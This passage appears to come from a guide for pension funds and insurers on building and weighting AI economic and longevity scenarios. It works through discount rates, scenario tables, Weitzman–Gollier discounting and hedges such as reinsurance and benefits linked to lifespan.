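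A board chooses its own expected-return discount rate, so it can't justify ignoring AI by saying that the market has already allowed for it. Similarly, a board can't assume that the euro curve beyond 20 years reflects the market's view of AI, because the curve moves towards an anchor calculated from past rates.

Boards that allow for AI in their expected returns can count it twice if share prices already reflect it. A share that costs 100, pays a dividend of 4 and grows 2% a year returns 6%. If investors come to expect 3% growth because of AI, and the price rises to 133, a new buyer gets a 3% dividend yield plus 3% growth, which is still 6%. A board that added the faster growth to the old 4% dividend yield would assume a 7% return, which only people who bought before the price rose could earn.

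### Futures in which money would not matter

Some people argue that a fund can ignore transformative AI because money would be useless after extinction or in extreme abundance. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average.

A pension fund should plan for the futures in which it still has to pay, so it can't reason like that borrower. If it held only half the money it needed because of a 50% chance of extinction, and humanity survived, its pensioners would get half their pensions.

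Leaving out the extremes of extinction and abundance gives slightly more weight to the other AI scenarios. Suppose a fund assigns a 70% probability to a future without transformative AI, 20% to AI that changes lifespans and the economy without ending scarcity, and 5% each to extinction and abundance. If the fund drops the two extremes, the 20% probability rises to about 22%.

Pensions could matter a great deal in that middle scenario. If the economy grew 10% a year for 20 years, output would be 6.7 times as large. If wages kept pace, a price-linked pension that started at half the average wage would end at about 7% of it. The pension would still buy the same basket of goods, but pensioners might struggle to afford housing or personal care if those costs rose with incomes. If wages fell behind, families would have less to spare for older relatives, who would depend on their pensions even more.

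Even if abundance arrived, the fund would still have to make the payments due before then. If it arrived in ten years, those would be the first ten payments on the example pension, which account for 8.98 of its 17.66 value, or about half.

Governments could change the rules during such a transition. They might tax the owners of AI to rescue pension funds, replace pensions with a universal income or cut benefits. They might also change only how pension liabilities are measured, as Congress did when it limited how much improvement in mortality plans can assume. That limit can reduce a plan's required contributions, but it doesn't change the pensions the plan owes.

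The IFRS Foundation requires insurers to ignore expected changes in the law that would alter their existing obligations until a legislature has substantively enacted those changes. Pension trustees would do well to follow the same rule, because a government under pressure might just as easily increase the benefits that pension funds owe as reduce them.

### What each mistake would cost

A fund could prepare for longer lives that never come, or fail to prepare for longer lives that do. How much either mistake costs depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a fund collects contributions for a member from age 45 to 65 and earns 2% a year after inflation. To pay the example pension for 22 years, it needs 0.73 times the annual pension each year. If the member will in fact draw the pension for 27 years, the bill depends on when the fund finds out:

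| Member's age when the fund finds out | Yearly contribution from then on | Change from the original 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.85 | +17% |
| 55 | 1.01 | +38% |
| 60 | 1.31 | +81% |
| 65 | None left to collect | Shortfall of 3.05, or 4.2 years of contributions |

If the fund prepares fully for five extra years from the start but learns when the member is 55 that they aren't coming, it will have overcharged by 17% for ten years and can then collect 21% less than the original rate for the next ten. The mistake is easy to correct if the same people pay throughout. Giving the extra years a 10% weight instead would raise contributions by only 1.7%.

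When contributions or prices are set too high or too low, a later correction often affects different people. If an employer overpays into a closed scheme and later recovers the surplus, workers who accepted lower pay rises in the meantime may get none of it back. Annuity customers who paid for an AI allowance and died early would also get nothing back. If a public plan collects too little, later taxpayers or younger members make up the difference.

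Competition discourages insurers from preparing on their own. An insurer that raised its annuity prices by 1.7% to allow for AI lengthening lives could lose business to one that made no allowance, so the insurers least prepared for longer lives could end up with the most annuities. Supervisors could avoid this by requiring the same minimum allowance from every insurer, but an error in that minimum could then affect all of them.

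The best argument against preparing heavily is that later generations may be much richer. If AI raised income growth from 1% to 3% a year for 30 years, incomes would end up 80% higher than without it. A pension costing 17% more would then take a share of income about a third smaller than the original pension would without AI. Charging today's workers more to spare later generations would move money from poorer people to richer ones. A sovereign fund that spends too little now would make the same transfer.

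That argument fails if AI lengthens lives without making the people who pay for pensions richer. In the economists' rapid AI scenario, the share of adults in or seeking work falls by about an eighth. If payroll shrank by the same proportion and pensions cost 17% more, their cost relative to payroll would rise by about a third. Later taxpayers would then have to cover the shortfall from a smaller payroll.

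## How would a fund build and weight AI scenarios?

A fund can use the same AI scenarios in its best estimate, its capital or its stress tests, so it can start building them before it has settled where they belong. The work has six steps:

1. Choose a few futures that differ in ways that matter to the fund.
2. Set growth, real interest rates, share returns, lifespans and inflation in each one so that they could plausibly occur together.
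3. Value the fund's assets and promises in each future.
4. Give each future a range of probabilities.
5. Find out which decisions change within those ranges.
6. Agree which events would make the fund revise the scenarios.

All the scenario figures below are illustrative, and the weights are arbitrary.

### Choosing the futures

*Implications of AI Advancement on Human Lifespan* (Tan, 2025) suggests a grid of lifespan scenarios that combines how long healthcare takes to adopt AI (three to five years, five to ten, or more than ten) with how much AI changes medicine (minimally, moderately or transformatively). Tan would also vary the effect by age group and test 5, 10 and 15 extra years of life against each type of product.

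A fund doesn't need to run all nine combinations. The speed of adoption hardly matters if AI changes medicine only minimally, but it decides who benefits if the change is transformative. At 2023 American death rates, only about a third of 80-year-old men would be alive in ten years, compared with nearly all 35-year-old men. A scheme whose members are mostly pensioners therefore needs separate fast and slow cases, while one with young members could merge them. Another essay in the Society of Actuaries collection gives regulation and unequal access to treatment as further reasons the effect might differ between groups.

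Tan's grid leaves out the economy. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) exercise that includes it. In both scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, and only the speed of adoption differs. In the slower scenario, investors lose patience in 2027 and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble, even though the technology is as capable as in the faster one. A crash in AI shares could therefore precede almost any long-term outcome, so a fund can treat it as a separate shock.

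The IMF's participants discussed each scenario twice, first assuming existing policies and then assuming that governments responded. A pension fund could do the same, because a new tax on capital or a change in the state pension age might affect it as much as the technology does.

*AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), has five ready-made scenarios, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Government departments can use them as a shared baseline, but they stop in 2030, so a pension fund would have to extend them by several decades.

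The Pensions Regulator tells UK trustees to test at least two climate scenarios, as far as they are able. Two are too few for AI, because a fund needs to separate a boom that enriches ordinary savers from one that doesn't. The example here uses three futures:

- **Unchanged:** AI brings no more than the gains already in the fund's assumptions.
- **Shared boom:** the economy grows much faster, most people become richer, and pensioners live ten years longer.
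- **Narrow boom:** growth and lifespans rise by the same amounts, but the owners of AI collect most of the income.

### Making the numbers fit together

Under the Ramsey rule with θ = 1 and, for simplicity, no impatience, the real rate equals the growth that bond buyers expect in their own spending. In the shared boom, that growth rises from 2% to 5%, and so does the real rate. In the narrow boom, the economy also grows 5% a year, but bond buyers expect their own spending to grow only 0.5%, so the real rate falls to 0.5%.

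The dividend formula gives the share price in each scenario. In the shared boom, dividend growth and the discount rate both rise by three percentage points, so the share in the earlier example, which pays a dividend of 4, stays at 100. In the narrow boom, suppose listed companies' dividends grow 3.5% a year, because new companies take some of the gains, and investors want a return of 6.5%, including a larger reward for risk. The price then rises to 133.

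| | Unchanged | Shared boom | Narrow boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Real interest rate | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Immediate change in share prices | None | None | +33% |
| Real return on shares afterwards | 6% | 9% | 6.5% |
| Years of pension | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Inflation | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Inflation is the hardest row to fill in. Rabobank's *The economic impact of AI* (2024) suggests simply asking whether AI raises demand, productivity or both. If both rise, prices come under upward pressure, the central bank raises interest rates, and real rates settle higher. If productivity rises but the gains go mainly to asset owners, demand lags, price pressure falls and the central bank cuts rates. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the IMF's participants could not settle whether inflation would rise or fall, since automation increases supply and investment while job losses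 reduce household spending.

Rabobank expects central banks to bring inflation back to 2% in every scenario, so the table's inflation rates of 3% and 1% are harsher than Rabobank's. It also expects real rates to settle slightly higher when the gains go to asset owners. But the table's 0.5% real rate in the narrow boom follows Maresca's second model, in which anxious workers save more. The asset manager Wellington has a related "messy transition" scenario, in which precautionary saving rises more than investment in the early stages.

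The example pension rises with inflation, so only the real rate affects its value. The value of a pension fixed in cash terms varies more between scenarios. With the table's inflation rates, it would be 22% lower in the shared boom and 75% higher in the narrow boom than in the unchanged future.

A fund could take growth and wages from a published model. One from Anthropic starts with the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task and how far it replaces workers. It turns these into paths for growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030, but doesn't assign probabilities to the paths. The fund would still have to add assumptions about lifespans and interest rates, and should compare the results with those of a model from an organisation that doesn't sell AI.

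### What the pension costs in each future

Ten more years of life always add payments, but the interest rate decides whether the pension's total value goes up or down:

| Real rate | Value of 22 payments | Value of 32 payments | Cost of longer life at that rate | 32 payments compared with the original 17.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20.78 | 29.50 | +42% | +67% |
| 2% | 17.66 | 23.47 | +33% | +33% |
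| 5% | 13.16 | 15.80 | +20% | −11% |

At a real rate of about 4.1%, the longer pension costs the same as the original. Above that rate the liability falls, even though the fund will pay pensions for ten more years.

An insurer whose inflation-linked bonds match the original 22 payments gains nothing if the interest rate rises to 5%, because its bonds fall to 13.16 while the annuities it owes cost 15.80. The relevant column for this insurer is the cost of longer life, which is at least 20% at every rate in the table.

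A pension fund with 70% in shares and 30% in the same bonds has different problems, and so does a sovereign fund with that mix. The sovereign fund starts with 100 and lets its government spend the expected real return each year. The last row of the next table adds a crash in which share prices and dividends halve permanently but lifespans and interest rates don't change.

| Future | Insurer: share of promises covered | Pension fund: share of promises covered | Sovereign fund: yearly spending |
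|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Shared boom | 83% | 103% | 7.4 |
| Narrow boom | 70% | 77% | 6.2 |
| Crash | 100% | 65% | 2.7 |

The insurer needs protection against longer lives and can ignore the crash. The crash cuts the sovereign fund's spending by 44%, but longer lives cost it nothing directly. The pension fund is exposed to both. Its 77% cover in the narrow boom also depends on its shares rising by a third. If private companies took all the gains and its shares didn't rise, its cover would be only 63%. Wellington expects lower real yields if an AI boom ends in a bust. If real yields fell to 0.5% during the crash, the pension fund's cover would drop from 65% to 60%.

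A fund that looked only at its assets would miss much of this. In MSCI's *Macro Scenarios in Focus*, an AI productivity boom raises the value of a hypothetical portfolio of shares, US bonds and property by about 3%, because gains on shares outweigh losses on bonds. At a 2% real rate, a gain of that size would cover less than a tenth of the cost of ten more years of life.

### Weighting the futures

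Suppose a fund gives the unchanged future a weight of 70% and each boom 15%. The pension's average value is:

0.70 × 17.66 + 0.15 × 15.80 + 0.15 × 29.50 = 19.16

This is 8.5% more than the original value. Other weights give very different answers:

| Unchanged | Shared boom | Narrow boom | Average value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 18.16 | +2.8% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 17.79 | +0.7% |
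| 70% | 15% | 15% | 19.16 | +8.5% |
| 70% | 5% | 25% | 20.53 | +16.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 20.16 | +14.1% |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from the shared boom to the narrow one adds nearly eight points to the cost. Raising the total chance of a boom from 30% to 50%, split equally, adds less than six. The fund therefore learns more from studying who would benefit from AI than from refining its estimate of whether a boom will happen. The shared boom would have to be more than six times as likely as the narrow one for their effects on the cost to cancel out.

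The insurer's average is slightly worse because higher rates don't help it. With weights of 70/15/15, its expected shortfall is 1.70, or 9.6% of the original value.

Surveys can inform these weights but can't determine them. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave a 14% chance of rapid AI progress, but that forecast covers what AI will be able to do, not death rates. Their answers on wealth are more useful for dividing the weight between the two booms. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the richest tenth of Americans to own 75% of national wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a share last reached in 1939. This supports giving somewhat more weight to the narrow boom, although concentrated wealth lowers interest rates only if its owners save most of the extra income.

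A range shows the fund's uncertainty better than a single number. If the fund can only put the probability of each boom between 5% and 25%, the average cost of the pension is between 0.7% and 16.2% above the original. That range is too wide to set a contribution rate, but it may be narrow enough for other decisions.

The weights should also agree with the fund's other assumptions. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports economists' median growth forecasts for mid-century as 2% with slow AI progress, 2.8% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. Weighted by the economists' own probabilities, these average 2.6%, close to their overall forecast of 2.5%. Weights of 70/15/15 on the three futures here imply average growth of 2.9%, so a fund that assumes 2% elsewhere would have to raise that assumption or shift weight toward the slower-growth futures.

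### Averaging uncertain interest rates

A fund that sees an even chance of real rates of 5% and 0.5% might discount every payment at the average, 2.75%. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, explains why that is wrong. A discount factor is the value today of 1 paid in the future. Weitzman averages these factors, weighted by probability, and then works out the single rate that would give the same result:

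A(t) = p₁/(1 + r₁)^t + p₂/(1 + r₂)^t

R(t) = A(t)^(−1/t) − 1

| Years until payment | Factor at 5% | Factor at 0.5% | Average factor | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.614 | 0.951 | 0.783 | 2.5% |
| 32 | 0.210 | 0.852 | 0.531 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 0.054 | 0.741 | 0.397 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.607 | 0.307 | 1.2% |

The equivalent rate falls towards the lowest possible rate because compounding makes distant payments almost worthless at 5%. The low-rate future accounts for 80% of the average discount factor at 32 years and 99% at 100 years. If both futures include ten more years of life, the average value of the pension is 22.65. Discounting at 2.75% would give 21.10, which is 7% too low.

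The result depends on rates staying high or low for a very long time. Weitzman allows for rates that eventually return to normal, provided they do so extremely slowly. The paper is about events generations or centuries away, and Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019) recommends the method for projects lasting 100 years or more. For payments within about 30 years, a fund can use the price of inflation-linked bonds. A 25-year-old's pension falls between these ranges, with payments 40 to 72 years away if people live longer.

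Weitzman also assumes that the size of the payment is the same in every future. This isn't true of pensions, because the last ten payments are due only if AI lengthens lives. A fund should therefore value the whole pension in each future before averaging, as the weighted example does.

The main challenge came from the economist Christian Gollier, who averaged what money invested today would grow to instead of what a future payment is worth today. Over 32 years, 1 grows to 4.76 at 5% and to 1.17 at 0.5%. The average is 2.97, equivalent to a rate of 3.5%. His equivalent rate rises towards the highest possible rate as the horizon lengthens. To pay 1 in 32 years, a fund would set aside 0.53 on Weitzman's calculation and 0.34 on Gollier's.

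In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the contradiction by asking how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each future. Once they adjust the probabilities for this, both methods give the same rate, which declines towards the lowest possible rate. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their spending (θ = 1), Weitzman's original formula is exactly right. Freeman (2010) also sides with Weitzman and proves that Gollier's original method can reject projects that would make people better off. But in *The real solution of the Weitzman-Gollier Puzzle*, Szekeres calls the case for declining rates a fallacy, and objects that most attempts to reconcile the two methods rely on risk aversion, which leaves the puzzle unsolved for someone who cares only about averages.

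A pension fund has a further reason for caution, whichever side is right. If it set aside 0.53 for every 1 it owed in 32 years and real rates stayed at 0.5%, it would have only 62% of the payment. If it set aside 0.34, it would have 40%. Only a fund that set aside 0.85, or bought a bond that fixed the rate, could be sure of paying in full.

### Responses that don't need an exact probability

Robert Lempert, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that relying on predictions when experts can't agree on the odds can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. The alternative is to start from a plan, test it against many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for changes that help in most of them.

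The insurer with matching bonds could compare three plans. It could do nothing, hold a reserve equal to its expected shortfall of 1.70, or buy longevity reinsurance for a fee of 3% of the expected payments. The table shows its surplus or shortfall, in years of pension:

| Future | Do nothing | Hold a reserve | Buy reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Shared boom | −2.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
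| Narrow boom | −8.7 | −7.0 | −0.6 |

If the two booms are equally likely, the average loss without reinsurance is 5.7 when a boom happens. The fee of about 0.5 pays for itself on average if the chance of a boom is above roughly 9%. Two insurers that put the chance at 15% and 40% should therefore make the same decision, so they don't need to agree on the probability. But a jump of ten years might also ruin the reinsurer. If the insurer expected to recover only half of what it was owed, the threshold would rise to about 19%.

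The reserve is too small for the narrow boom, but at a 2% real rate it would cover between two and three extra years of life. If lives don't lengthen, the insurer keeps the money. Tan suggests a similar margin in the assumed rate of mortality improvement, adjusted as evidence about AI in medicine emerges. The margin has to suit the product, because an insurer that overestimates medical progress will hold too little for its life insurance, while underestimating it will leave too little for annuities.

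Linking benefits to lifespan reduces the cost of longer lives in every scenario. Suppose a plan starts pensions half a year later for each extra year of life expectancy, so that ten extra years move the starting age from 65 to 70. Compared with 22 years of payments from 65 at the same interest rate, the pension would cost 18% more at a real rate of 0.5%, 6% more at 2% and 13% less at 5%. Without the adjustment, it would cost 42%, 33% and 20% more. Members who kept working would also contribute for longer.

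This moves part of the risk to members, and it is unfair to those who do heavy work or who don't live longer themselves. It can't help with people who have already retired unless the plan is allowed to reduce their payments. A fund holding the matching bonds would have to cut pensions by 17% in the shared boom and 30% in the narrow one to make its money last. Plans that want such a rule should adopt it early, before members know whether they will gain or lose from it.

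Review triggers cost a fund almost nothing. Tan recommends watching for signs that appear before death rates change, such as fewer late-stage diagnoses where hospitals use AI imaging, or higher success rates in surgery with AI-assisted robots. A fund could also track wages and long-term real yields to tell the two booms apart. Both should rise in a shared boom, while weak wages and falling yields would suggest a narrow one. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend tracking AI adoption and investment in close to real time, and updating scenarios regularly as the technology advances.

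The fund should decide in advance how far each signal would move its weights. Suppose it gives the two booms a combined weight of 30%, and judges that a successful trial of a drug against ageing is three times as likely if a boom with longer lives is coming as if it isn't. A successful trial would then raise the odds of a boom from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56%. If the fund still splits the weight equally between the booms, the average cost of the pension rises from 8.5% to 16% above the original. The trustees could agree now to order a new valuation within three months of such a result, instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.
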